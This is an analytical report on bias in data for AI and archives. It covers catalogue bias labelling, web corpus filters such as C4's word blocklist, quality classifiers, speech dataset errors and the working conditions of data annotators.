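Participants disagreed most about stereotypes. One description listed housekeeping among the subjects of a woman's newspaper cuttings. A participant warned that the Stereotype label could do her an injustice if housekeeping had been her life's mission. Another thought the cataloguer's mistake was to summarise her reading as "general interests", when a man might have been called an avid researcher of the same subjects. The program couldn't have shown them these different reasons for accepting or rejecting the same label.

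The hardest case concerned a person in the archive's records who had described themselves as a "Highland traveler". A present-day member of the community asked the archive to replace the term, now considered derogatory, with "Gypsy Roma Traveler". The archivist who described the case asked whether the decision belonged to the current community or to the person who had used the term. Another participant raised the same problem with words that trans people once used for themselves but that many now find offensive.

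The group agreed that it was best to include as many of the terms as possible and explain them, though this would make descriptions clumsy. An archive can do this because a description has room for two terms, but it wouldn't work for a yes-or-no choice such as the one about the letter sorter's "abusive" tag.

The charts were harder to interpret than the descriptions. One archivist was fascinated to see the papers of Godfrey Thomson among the collections with the most flags, and wondered whether his early interest in eugenics explained them. It may have, but the table showed total counts, so a large collection could rank highly because it contained more text. Another participant suspected that a data problem caused the high count for a collection of photographic slides. Dividing each count by the number of descriptions in the collection would have been a useful first check.

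### Whom the team consulted

The procedure calls for joint research with representatives of five stakeholder groups. The published studies show that the team reached some groups much better than others.

| Group | At the archive | Whom the team consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | The four authors | All four |
| Producers | Current and former staff, interns and volunteers who wrote descriptions | Current staff |
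| Institution providing access | The archive and the university | The archive's staff, as collaborators |
| People represented | Everyone the catalogue describes | No one, as a group |
| Users | Visitors who search the catalogue | Four researchers who tested the workshop |

In 2020, Havens and colleagues acknowledged most of these gaps. They could not interview people who had died, so they wrote a data biography and promised to respect any request to take down personal information. They had also planned to speak to a varied selection of visitors, who were easier to reach. By 2025, the only people resembling visitors they had consulted were four researchers in a trial run of the workshop. One of them said the charts were a reminder that particular people had written the descriptions at a particular time. Several workshop participants thought the team should ask visitors directly, or ask the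 staff who answer visitors' questions.

Under the procedure, researchers should also begin from minoritized people. The team mostly consulted the people who write the catalogue. They are experts, and many belong to a gender the catalogue has neglected, but they also have power over how it describes everyone else. In the 2022 paper, the team promised to include trans and gender-diverse people, who were missing from the team, but the 2025 paper reports no separate work with them. Someone from the Traveller community might have had more to say about "Highland traveler" than the archivists did.

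The people who took part also resembled one another. All five annotators were women doing doctorates. The workshop participants described themselves as "female", "cisgender female" or "female-ish" and worked for the same university. Havens and colleagues argue that a dataset made by women challenges the viewpoint of the men who long dominated written English. It may well, but five doctoral students could share assumptions about class or paid work that a retired housekeeper would notice, and the Occupation label may reflect one of them.

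All the evidence comes from one institution. The Newcastle project, which has a grant from The National Archives according to Research Libraries UK, should show whether the models are useful on a second catalogue. If they fail there, different cataloguing habits might be the cause.

Nobody compared the project with one that skipped the procedure. A second team could take the same descriptions and budget, use an existing list of bias types and skip the interviews. Archivists and visitors could then review flags from both systems without knowing which system produced them. The second team would probably miss omissions, since the first team had planned to look only for stereotypes. But a literature search or a few hours with the catalogue might also have suggested a label for omissions, and without the comparison it is hard to say how much the rest of the procedure contributed.

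### Millions of records and a list of words

Like the Edinburgh team, a larger European project aims to make bias visible without deleting it. DE-BIAS's *Detecting and Cur(at)ing Harmful Language in Cultural Heritage Collections* (2024) describes a collaboration of 11 partners that ran from January 2023 to December 2024. The partners worked with marginalised communities to build a vocabulary of contentious terms in several languages. Their tool searches catalogue records for these terms and explains each term's history and how people see it now. The tool is part of Europeana, a website that brings together digitised collections from across Europe. According to *Don’t Erase, Inform! Detecting and Contextualizing Harmful Language in Cultural Heritage Collections* (2025), it has processed over 7.9 million records.

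That is several hundred times as many descriptions as the Edinburgh annotators labelled, though the number of records processed doesn't show how often the tool was right or whether readers learned anything. DE-BIAS also involved affected communities more directly than the Edinburgh project did. It starts from a list of words and combines it with language models, partly because many of the terms are derogatory only in some contexts. Its main disadvantage is that a description can be biased without containing any of the listed words.

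The Edinburgh catalogue says that Dr Susan Binnie Anderson, who was married with two small children, "found it difficult to keep her medical career going". No word in this description is offensive, so a vocabulary of offensive terms is unlikely to flag it. The description may imply that motherhood and medicine are incompatible, or it may accurately report Anderson's experience, and it gives no information about her husband's career for comparison. A classifier trained on omissions and stereotypes might flag it, but an archivist would still have to investigate.

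In slides about the vocabulary, DE-BIAS acknowledged that a description can also be biased by what it leaves out. A later project, *Mapping gaps*, uses photographic collections to develop a dashboard that would show archives where their records are incomplete or unbalanced. The dashboard would bring the European work closer to the Edinburgh team's interest in omissions.

### When a chatbot writes the catalogue

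Archives have far more material than their staff can describe, so some are considering using chatbots to help. In *‘Appears to be about’*, Wise, Fenlon and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 4o on 140 items from a volunteer-run archive of 4-H, the largest youth development organisation in the United States. Havens was a co-author. The team used informal prompts, as volunteers without AI training might, and asked for records in Dublin Core, a standard with 15 basic fields such as creator, date and subject. Five people then checked the records against the original items.

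On average, about 70% of the fields in a record were accurate. The chatbot was usually right when it answered "unknown", but it often invented something plausible instead. It assigned items to collections that did not exist. Given a scan of a videotape box labelled with the name of a production company, "The Production Center at Arthur Young", it described the item as a brochure created by a person named Arthur Young. In one case, it made up a transcription of a document and then wrote a catalogue record that accurately described the made-up text.

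Newer models with better prompts would probably do better. Wise and colleagues say that their small sample and the pace of change in AI limit how far the results generalise. They recommend using chatbots for rough drafts and having a person check every item.

The assessors also rated the records as mostly objective, largely because the chatbot often took its wording from the documents. The Edinburgh archivists would have reason to be wary of this, since they worried about descriptions that archives had inherited from collectors and repeated for decades. A chatbot that copies a document's wording can also repeat its omissions. If the minutes of a 1950s meeting name the men who spoke and thank "the ladies" for lunch, a faithful summary will leave the women unnamed.

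Language models may also help find such problems. Wise and colleagues cite a 2025 user study by Roke in which Anthropic's Claude flagged bias in catalogue records and helped update the wording. The Edinburgh team's reason for avoiding pretrained models matters less to an archive that only wants a list of descriptions to review. Such an archive could give a language model the Edinburgh labels and have archivists compare its flags with those of the simpler classifiers.

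## Who is included: how the selection of text favours some speakers and institutions

The Edinburgh team knew which 1,231 collections its text came from, but people who build web corpora start with billions of pages and usually know little about the people behind them. They would struggle to answer even the first of the four power relations questions, about who or what the research includes. Other researchers have tried to answer it, mostly by running filters on text whose writers they know something about or by comparing a corpus before and after filtering.

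### What a quality filter rewards

When OpenAI built its language model GPT-3 in 2020, it used a classifier to pick "high-quality" web pages. It had trained the classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on the forum Reddit from a random sample of the web, so a page's score measured how closely it resembled those three sources. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. They chose these newspapers because they could match each school to public data about its area.

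Newspapers from schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher on average, as did those from larger schools. Each effect was small. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores were about one point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where 17 more adults in every hundred were college graduates. Combined, the effects could make a larger difference. By the study's coefficients, a newspaper from a school in a wholly urban county would score about 12 points higher than one from a school in a wholly rural county if the urban school also had four times as many pupils and its area had four times the home values and 60% graduates instead of 20%. All these characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

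Subject matter made more difference. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and pieces that used words such as "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower. The comparison of schools didn't control for subject, so part of the gap between rich and poor areas may come from what the pupils chose to write about.

The scores didn't match other ideas of quality either. Articles from unreliable news outlets scored as well as those from reliable ones, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction.

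Filters made of simple rules can also affect some writers more than others. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites, using each site's "about" page to learn who ran it and where. One set of rules, from DeepMind's Gopher model, drops pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. It removed 16% of counsellors' pages and 42% of jewellery designers'. Rates varied much less by region, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia. The team read pages on heavily filtered topics, such as fashion and online shops, and found lists of products that had probably relied on pictures. They also found that language filters can drop English pages from countries where most people speak another language, because the filters assume that each page contains only one language.

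### The words that C4's makers banned

C4's list of obscene words was originally compiled to stop a search engine from suggesting them. C4's makers used the list to drop every page that contained any of them, which removed about 30 million of the remaining 395 million pages.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined a sample of 100,000 pages that the word list had removed. Only 31% belonged to clusters of mostly sexual text. Other clusters dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. Of the sampled pages that mentioned "lesbian", 22% were neither offensive nor sexual, as were 36% of those that mentioned "gay". Several of these pages were about same-sex relationships or marriage. Most of the pages mentioning either word were the kind the makers wanted to remove, but the list could not separate them from the rest.

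Dodge and colleagues also sorted pages by dialect, using a classifier that other researchers had trained on tweets and census data. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those labelled White-aligned English.

The classifier behind this apparently enormous gap makes a lot of mistakes. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) recruited three native speakers of African American English to check 1,054 texts from C4 that the classifier had assigned to their dialect. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts classified with the least confidence, but in only 23% of those classified with the most. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. Some of the missing 42% was therefore probably spam.

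Deas and colleagues used a program to look for 17 grammatical features of African American English, such as leaving out "is" in "he running". Every feature was rarer after blocklist filtering than before, and the ranking of the most common features changed. Since some features are more common in the South or among working-class speakers, the blocklist may have removed more of some speakers' English than of others'.

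### Newer corpora and filters

Deas and colleagues then used the same fallible classifier to count African American English documents in 12 open corpora, most of them newer than C4. The share classified as African American English was 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which was lightly filtered, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text. The team also tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality. Thirteen gave lower scores to pages labelled as African American English than to pages labelled as White mainstream English.

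Document counts don't show whose language a dataset contains. About 12% of the C4 documents labelled as African American English shared substantial runs of text with hip hop lyrics. Of the texts in which the native speakers found features of the dialect, they judged 51% unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were adverts from companies' social media accounts, including one that invited readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below". A model trained on this text would learn about the dialect partly from advertisers imitating it. The annotators also thought that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed no more often than chance would predict, so that figure is weak evidence of how speakers in general would judge the texts.

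Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, studied whom web pages mention, rather than who writes them. They took five samples of about 100,000 pages each from Common Crawl, found the names of people with entries in the public database Wikidata, and ran seven filters. The table shows how many mentions three of these filters removed. "Post-colonial" is the study's term for people from formerly colonised countries and from minorities such as African Americans.

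| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's list of obscene words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Resemblance to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list removed mentions of women nearly twice as often as mentions of men, while the quality filters removed mentions of men more often. Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasise the harm to women, because the quality filters kept most of the text that other filters had flagged as toxic and so can't be removing men for appearing in harmful text. This is a fair point about the reasons for removal, but the quality filters have a larger effect on the text left for a model to learn from. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering. By the study's figures, the word list would reduce this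 share to 21.2%, and the Reddit-based filter would raise it to 24.7%.

The starting figure of 21.5% is a bigger imbalance than any of these filters produced. It partly reflects the makeup of Wikidata, which includes far more men and leaves out everyone who isn't well known enough to have an entry.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, followed this with an audit of four filters and three guardrails, programs that check a chatbot's inputs or outputs. The obscene-word list flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48% of those that mentioned cisgender people. All three guardrails also flagged sentences mentioning transgender people more often. A list of slurs flagged them less often, at 3.5% compared with 5.7% for sentences mentioning cisgender people.

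Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The obscene-word list therefore flagged 77% of the sentences about transgender people that any filter flagged. This figure doesn't measure how likely a sentence about transgender people is to be flagged, because the calculation leaves out sentences that passed all four filters.

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students which of 500 sentences they would remove, and the students would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The team had chosen many of the sentences because the filters and guardrails disagreed on them, so the filters may do better on ordinary text. The students wanted to remove some advertisements for sex work because these treated women as commodities, but keep others because sex workers might otherwise go unrepresented, and a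 better word list wouldn't settle which ones to keep.

All these audits depend on developers publishing their filters or describing them well enough for others to copy. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that in recent ones, developers mostly do neither. Google's report on its Gemma models, for example, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" without giving details. For the most widely used commercial models, outsiders can't test whose text the developers removed.

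### Who supplies the data

Filters can only select from data that someone has already collected. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) traced 3,916 public datasets back to their sources in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*. They belong to the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits training data. Developers use the audited text datasets after pretraining, to teach a model to follow instructions or to prefer some answers over others.

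Organisations in North America and Europe had made the datasets containing 93% of the text and more than 60% of the hours of speech and video. Organisations in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2%. The number of languages had grown to over 600, but their shares hadn't become significantly more equal since 2013. Longpre and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one party has everything. The coefficient stayed above 0.7.

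A coefficient of 0 is unrealistic because languages differ hugely in how many people speak them. An organisation's address is a poor guide to whose words it collected, because a university in California can build a dataset of Swahili. The address is better evidence of who made decisions such as what to collect and which labels to use.

Much of the data also comes from a few sources. YouTube supplied nearly a million hours of speech and about as many of video, while no other source reached 100,000 hours of either. Encyclopedias, mainly Wikipedia, supplied over a trillion of the 2.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in the text datasets. In an open copy of the Reddit-linked pages that OpenAI used for pretraining, Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of websites supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC and *The Guardian* at the top.

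More and more of the text comes from other companies' models. Of the datasets with machine-written text, 15% used an unspecified version of ChatGPT and 14% used GPT-4, both from OpenAI, whose terms forbid using this text to build competing models. Mostly because of terms like these, 99.8% of the text in the audit came with some non-commercial restriction from its source, although the datasets' own licences restricted only 21% of it. It is unclear whether courts would enforce all these terms, but a cautious small developer may obey them anyway. A company that supplies training text can therefore influence who gets to build a rival, a kind of power that counts of languages or dialects don't measure.

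### Choosing which speech a machine should understand

Markl and McNulty (2022), in *Language technology practitioners as language managers*, argue that people who build speech datasets make language policy, as governments do when they choose the language of schools, though usually without calling it that. They borrow the term "language policy arbiter" for someone with an outsized influence on how a policy is made or carried out. An engineer who decides which accents to record, or which test a speech recogniser must pass, decides whose speech the product will handle well.

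Some of these decisions have effects for decades. In the late 1980s, Texas Instruments and its partners recorded 630 people for a collection called TIMIT. They deliberately covered eight American dialect regions, but most of the speakers were company employees in Dallas, and most appear to have been white. The makers wanted material for research and had no reason to expect it to be used to judge commercial products thirty years later. Markl and McNulty therefore place the responsibility on the people who still use it. If a test contains hardly any African American English, a company's speech recogniser can fail on that dialect and still score well.

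Collecting speech from customers or volunteers doesn't solve the problem, because neither group is a cross-section of the population. When Markl and McNulty looked at the English part of Mozilla's Common Voice, only 15% of the volunteers had identified themselves as female, and the list of accents they could choose from had no entry for African American English.

In *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets*, Lau, Chen and colleagues (2025), all at Google, examined a later version of Common Voice, Google's FLEURS and Facebook's VoxPopuli. They measured the recordings automatically and asked native speakers of about 40 languages to review 100 sentences from each. Some sections contained little or none of the language they were labelled as. In the FLEURS section labelled as Hong Kong Cantonese, about 90% of the sentences are in Standard Written Chinese, which is based on Mandarin,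 and none are in written Cantonese. The section labelled as Egyptian Arabic is 99% Modern Standard Arabic, which people learn at school and use on formal occasions. In Common Voice, all the Zulu recordings came from one person.

Someone who counts languages would include all of these. A test may not reveal the mistake either, because a speech recogniser trained on mislabelled Cantonese will do well if the test data is mislabelled in the same way. The failure becomes obvious when a Cantonese speaker dictates a message and gets something closer to Mandarin.

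VoxPopuli had no problems of this kind. It consists of speeches in the European Parliament, in languages with official spellings that their speakers learned at school. Lau and colleagues found that a dataset's quality generally rose with the institutional support for its language.

Their main case is Taiwanese Southern Min, a historically unwritten language. Some people now write it in Chinese characters, some in Latin letters and some in a mixture. Taiwan's Ministry of Education recommended a set of characters between 2007 and 2009, but speakers still haven't settled on one system. The language's Common Voice section holds 21 hours of audio, of which only about 10 are speech. Nearly every prompt is a single word or short phrase written twice, first in characters and then in Latin letters, but speakers read it aloud only once.

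When Lau and colleagues contacted the contributors, they learned that the contributors had deliberately included both writing systems so that nobody would be shut out. Most speakers of the language can't read or write it well, and those who can are used to different systems. However, including both made the data nearly unusable for everyone.

Lau and colleagues recommend that projects survey how a community writes, choose a writing system together with linguists and speakers, and give contributors firm instructions. This would produce better recordings, but it would also turn dataset makers into the language planners that Markl and McNulty describe, and make it harder for people who read only the other system to take part. A project could avoid some of this by showing each contributor their preferred script and storing the two versions separately, though it would still have to decide which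 script the finished recogniser should produce.

### Three explanations for a gap

A group may be missing from a dataset because someone left it out on purpose, because the makers took whatever text was easy or cheap to get, or because the group had less chance to publish. The remedies differ, so it matters which explanation the evidence supports.

The evidence for deliberate exclusion is thin. The best example is the Apple manager's "premium market" remark about African American English. Apple was working on Singaporean English at the time, so it wasn't avoiding every variety outside the mainstream. But the story is second-hand and concerns one conversation in 2015. C4's makers meant to filter out pornography, and nothing suggests that they intended to exclude a dialect.

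Convenience and cost explain more of the cases whose history is known. Texas Instruments recorded its own staff, and C4's makers used someone else's list.

Unequal access to publishing is the hardest to measure. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 51% of C4's pages were hosted in the United States. For every 10,000 American pages there were about 340 from India and 3 from Nigeria, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Counting pages by where they are hosted exaggerates the gap, because a Nigerian business may host its site on an American server. Unequal access is surely part of the explanation, but researchers can't tell from these figures how large a part.

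Comparing a corpus before and after a filter separates the filter's effect from everything that came earlier. It can't show whether people chose the filter for its effects or for convenience, because a blocklist removes the same pages whatever its creators intended. To learn that, researchers need interviews, emails or budgets. The Taiwanese case shows how much a few questions to contributors can change the interpretation. Such comparisons also treat the unfiltered corpus as the starting point, although Common Crawl is itself a selection from the web.

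The explanations can also change over time. In 2019, developers used the obscene-word list for convenience. Since Dodge and colleagues published their results in 2021, a developer who knows about them and still uses the list has accepted its side effects, even if they are unwanted.

### Whether the text was there to collect

A developer accused of excluding people might reply that a corpus can only reflect existing text. By this argument, if few people write web pages in African American English, a web corpus will contain little of it without anyone having exercised power.

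Counts by Deas and colleagues partly support this. They found that about one page in 1,300 in C4 is in African American English. The blocklist removed over a third of the pages in the dialect, but even without it the share would have been only about one in 880. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. Many speakers also switch to standard English when they write for strangers, so even a complete copy of the web would underrepresent how they talk.

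Developers who start from the same supply of text can produce very different corpora. RedPajama-v2 and FineWeb-Edu both consist entirely of Common Crawl pages, but the share of African American English is between 100 and 300 times higher in RedPajama-v2. Developers can also change how often a model sees each text. Olmo 3's developers repeated the pages they preferred up to seven times, and they could have repeated others. The supply limits how much distinct text a corpus can contain, but developers can still change the proportions.

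Not every gap in a corpus is an exercise of power by the people who built it. C4's blocklist is an example of such power, because its makers chose it without giving a say to the people whose pages it removed, most of whom will never know. The small number of pages from Nigeria isn't enough on its own, because no dataset maker decided how many Nigerians would have websites. Powerful people may well have influenced that number, but showing that would require studying telephone companies and governments instead of corpora.

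A skewed filter is not always a mistake. FineWeb-Edu's makers wanted educational text, and a developer building a chemistry tutor may want the same. Such a filter is harder to defend when a developer markets a model trained on the filtered text as suitable for everyone.

Developers can also create text that isn't on the web. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters on transcripts of interviews with speakers of African American English, and 11 of them scored the transcripts higher than tweets or song lyrics. Such transcripts are scarce online because somebody has to find willing speakers, record them and pay for transcription. The housing association would face similar costs if it wanted to include the tenants who phone.

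## Who defines the labels: instructions, pay and authority in annotation work

Filters determine which text ends up in a dataset, but someone also has to decide what the labels on that text mean. One question in the bias-aware methodology is how a project will define knowledge, and with annotated data, a project does this in practice by deciding which labels to accept as correct.

Suppose the software firm now needs labels for 50,000 tenants' letters, far more than three office workers could read. It could send them to an outsourcing company, where annotators work in teams under managers, or to a crowdwork platform, which mostly uses algorithms to check freelancers' work. Either way, the annotators would probably never meet a tenant or the repairs manager.

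### From the client to the annotator

This table follows the letter about mould through the outsourcing company.

| Stage | Who decides | What happens to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The landlords who buy the sorter | They want to catch emergencies such as burst pipes |
| Guideline | The software firm | "Urgent" means a danger within two days |
| Annotation tool | The software firm | The menu offers only "urgent" and "routine" |
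| Briefing | A team leader at the outsourcing company | The leader tells annotators to treat damp as routine |
| Labelling | An annotator | The annotator reads about the baby's cot and has to choose |
| Checking | A reviewer | The reviewer changes "urgent" to "routine" |

Other people have decided most of what "urgent" means before the annotator reads the letter. The annotator still has to interpret cases nobody foresaw, such as mould that triggers a child's asthma, but the reviewer can overrule that interpretation. The finished dataset will contain one label for the letter, with no record of these decisions.

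### Fieldwork in Buenos Aires and Sofia

For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two annotation companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They conducted 24 interviews with annotators and managers at these companies, managers at similar companies in Iraq, Kenya and India, and staff at a computer vision company in Berlin. The Buenos Aires company employed about 200 data workers, mostly young people from very poor neighbourhoods. The Sofia company used about 60 freelancers, all refugees and migrants from the Middle East.

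The annotators in the study labelled images, not text. The findings about clients and managers probably apply to text annotation too, since the contracts work in much the same way. The finding that labels seemed obvious to annotators may not apply, because interpreting a sentence often requires more context than outlining a car door.

In one Sofia project, the client wanted labelled photographs for a facial recognition model. The client emailed instructions for annotators to mark each face as male or female, put it in an age band and choose one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or "Afroamerican". The list had no obvious place for people from the Middle East, including the annotators. Yet Ali, who managed the project, said nobody had asked him a question about it. When the researcher wondered how anyone could tell that a woman was over 65, Ali zoomed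 in on the skin around her eyes and said everything was clear.

The company's founder, Eva, considered this one of its most controversial projects. She said the company usually obeyed clients because their interpretations usually made sense. People at both companies defined quality as doing what the client expected.

In a Buenos Aires project, annotators had to count vehicles at a petrol station and invent their own categories because the client had given none. They struggled to decide whether an SUV was a car and worried about what the client wanted. An analyst said the team tried to guess what the client would value most. Elisabeth, a reviewer, recalled an earlier project in which she had been certain of her interpretation until the client corrected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along.

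Miceli and colleagues explain this behaviour with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose a classification and make it seem natural. On this account, clients rarely need to force categories on annotators, because annotators accept both the categories and the clients' right to choose them.

The evidence that annotators seldom questioned categories is stronger than the evidence for why. An annotator may call a label obvious because they agree with it or because they have learned not to question it. The interviews in Sofia make it especially hard to tell which, because most of the annotators spoke limited English, the company proposed the interviewees, and another interviewee translated for some of them. Ali may have had doubts that he couldn't express in English or didn't want to share with a visitor his boss had let in.

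### Instructions, menus and bans

Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, extended this research to platforms and text. "Dispositif" is Michel Foucault's term for a network of rules, practices and objects that together make one way of doing things seem normal. The researchers collected 210 instruction documents and conducted 55 interviews, 41 of them with workers. They also signed up for and completed tasks on three platforms operating in Venezuela, and observed work at an outsourcing company in Buenos Aires. The two studies both quote the same interview with Eva, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

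One platform asked workers to sort messages into "hate speech" and "none". The instructions defined hate speech partly as negativity or violence towards people because of a "protected attribute", a concept the client had taken from American law. Gonzalo, who labelled hateful posts for the same platform, said the examples in the instructions were easy but the real posts weren't. According to Gonzalo, the client would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though a Latino would read it differently, and marked workers wrong when they disagreed.

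That sentence seems to fit the written definition, because US law prohibits discrimination based on national origin. If Gonzalo described the marking correctly, the client's answer key mattered more than its definition. In that case, a researcher who read only the guideline would misunderstand what the labels meant.

The annotation tools limited workers further. On all three platforms, workers had to choose from the client's menu and couldn't add a label or suggest a change, though one platform accepted comments on some tasks. Clients sometimes corrected mistakes. The instructions for one set of street images at first had no label for people lying on the ground or on benches, and the client later added one. Workers who sleep in or walk through cities where many people are homeless might have pointed this out sooner if they could have sent comments. In Buenos Aires, the outsourcing company's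 managers wrote instructions together with the company's largest client.

The platforms measured "accuracy" in three ways. They repeated items to see whether a worker gave the same answer, compared workers' answers with labels the client already had, and compared workers' answers with each other. These checks can catch people who click at random, but they can also penalise a worker who is right when the client or the majority is wrong.

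Workers responded by writing guides for one another in Spanish. The guides translated the English instructions, explained how to avoid bans and helped workers stay close to the majority's answers. This is a problem for anyone who uses inter-annotator agreement as evidence of quality, because the usual measures depend on annotators working independently. A high kappa could be partly due to many annotators having read the same guide.

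Workers who disagreed could also lose pay. In one set of instructions, the client said it valued workers' individual opinions but warned that it would ban people who gave low-quality answers and not pay them. Workers earned between $15 and $60 a week, averaging about $20, which was far above the Venezuelan minimum wage, reported as about $1 a month in March 2021. The platforms held back earnings until a worker reached a minimum of $5 to $12, and anyone banned before then lost the money. One worker, Olivia, had diabetes, paid for her own insulin and had no other income.

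The platforms could pay better than local employers and still have a lot of power over their workers. The better pay made workers more afraid of being banned. Workers in Buenos Aires earned $1.70 an hour in 2019, the legal minimum, but many were proud to have a steady desk job. They also had some power, since they had organised and won fixed salaries and benefits.

### From the workplace to the finished model

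Interviews and instruction documents are good evidence of who wrote a guideline, who could object to it and what workers might lose by objecting, but weaker evidence of how common these conditions are. Miceli and Posada found their Venezuelan interviewees through workers' groups on Facebook and Discord, and then through those workers' contacts. Workers recruited this way may be better informed than others, or have more complaints.

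Neither study measured how a client's definitions affect a finished model. A definition might change one label in a hundred and make no noticeable difference, or it might change most of the labels on posts about Latin American migrants and make a moderation system useless for those posts. Researchers could test this by giving the same posts to two randomly chosen groups of annotators, one with the client's guideline and the other with a guideline that annotators had helped revise. They could then train a model on each set of labels and compare the models' mistakes.

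Miceli and Posada suggest that better working conditions would also improve the data. The machine learning practitioners they interviewed agreed that outsourcing companies delivered higher quality than the cheaper platforms. This supports the suggestion, but pay isn't the only difference, since outsourcing companies also keep the same team throughout a project and let clients talk to its managers.

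### Applying a definition or giving an opinion

A client could fairly answer that data are useless without consistent instructions. If each annotator interprets "urgent" differently, the sorter will learn a mix of their interpretations, and two tenants with the same leak may wait for different lengths of time. Eva similarly said that labelling problems usually came from different interpretations, not laziness.

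Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that a project should decide whether it wants annotators to apply a definition someone else has written (prescriptive annotation) or give their own view (descriptive annotation). Neither is better in general, but a project that doesn't choose may end up with labels that neither reflect a consistent policy nor provide a useful survey of opinion.

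They illustrated the difference with an experiment in which 60 annotators, randomly assigned to three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
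| Control | Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, using a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | Answer the same question, using detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Most surprisingly, a short definition did not increase agreement in the control group, whose annotators seem to have relied on their own opinions. Detailed guidance did increase agreement, so the people who write the examples and rule on borderline cases may have more influence than those who write the definition.

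This experiment supports both the client's argument that instructions produce consistency and Miceli's argument that they can replace annotators' judgments with someone else's. The arguments are compatible because prescriptive annotation is meant to replace those judgments. The groups differed only in their instructions, so the extra agreement didn't come from harsher discipline. The need for consistency justifies a detailed guideline, but not banning people who question it or hiding what the labels are for.

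Prescriptive annotation is right when a system has to apply one rule to everyone. Social media companies need it to enforce their content policies, and *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends it for moderation systems. The housing association needs it for the label "urgent" because tenants facing the same danger should be able to expect the same treatment. Röttger and colleagues add that a written guideline lets outsiders see and dispute the belief behind the labels. But outsiders need access to the guideline to do this, and Facebook's 300-page guidelines for moderators, for example, reached the press through a whistleblower.

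Descriptive annotation suits projects that need to know what people think. The association might want to know whether tenants find its automatic replies insulting, and it couldn't learn this from a manager's definition of "insulting". But such a survey needs the right people, and many of them. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's views on each item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators. In one project they cite, 641 annotators labelled only 15 examples. If a project then merges the answers by majority vote, it loses most of the information it collected about people's views.

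The platform that asked for workers' opinions while threatening to ban them combined the two approaches badly. Its workers had a strong reason to guess the expected answer, so their labels were not a reliable record of what they thought.

The distinction doesn't determine who should write a prescriptive definition. Röttger and colleagues warn that those making this choice can disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people aren't involved. The repairs manager could involve tenants in writing or replacing the two-day rule and still require every annotator to follow the result.

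### Pay and conditions in 2025 and 2026

Miceli's fieldwork took place between 2019 and 2021, and some workers have since investigated their own conditions. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025) describes Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which 25 data workers from ten countries chose research questions about their workplaces. They produced 21 works, including reports, podcasts and comics, on subjects such as unpaid wages and the psychological effects of the job. The project pays participants for all their hours and selects people who already belong to unions, works councils or similar groups. Selecting organised workers makes sense for their safety, because they have support if an employer retaliates, but it also means that their accounts can reveal problems without showing how widespread they are.

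Many annotators don't know what their labels are for. Miceli, in *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, recalls meeting Syrian refugees in Bulgaria who labelled satellite images for drones. The 2020 study found that annotators often knew little about the machine learning process their work fed, especially in Sofia and to a lesser extent in Buenos Aires. Workers who don't know how their labels will be used can't object to that use or warn the client that its categories don't suit it.

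Workers in richer countries make similar complaints. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on American data workers, describes low wages, unpaid training and unclear standards for judging their work. According to the report, workers also value the job's flexibility. The union has an interest in the subject, but its account of unclear standards matches what platform workers said in Venezuela.

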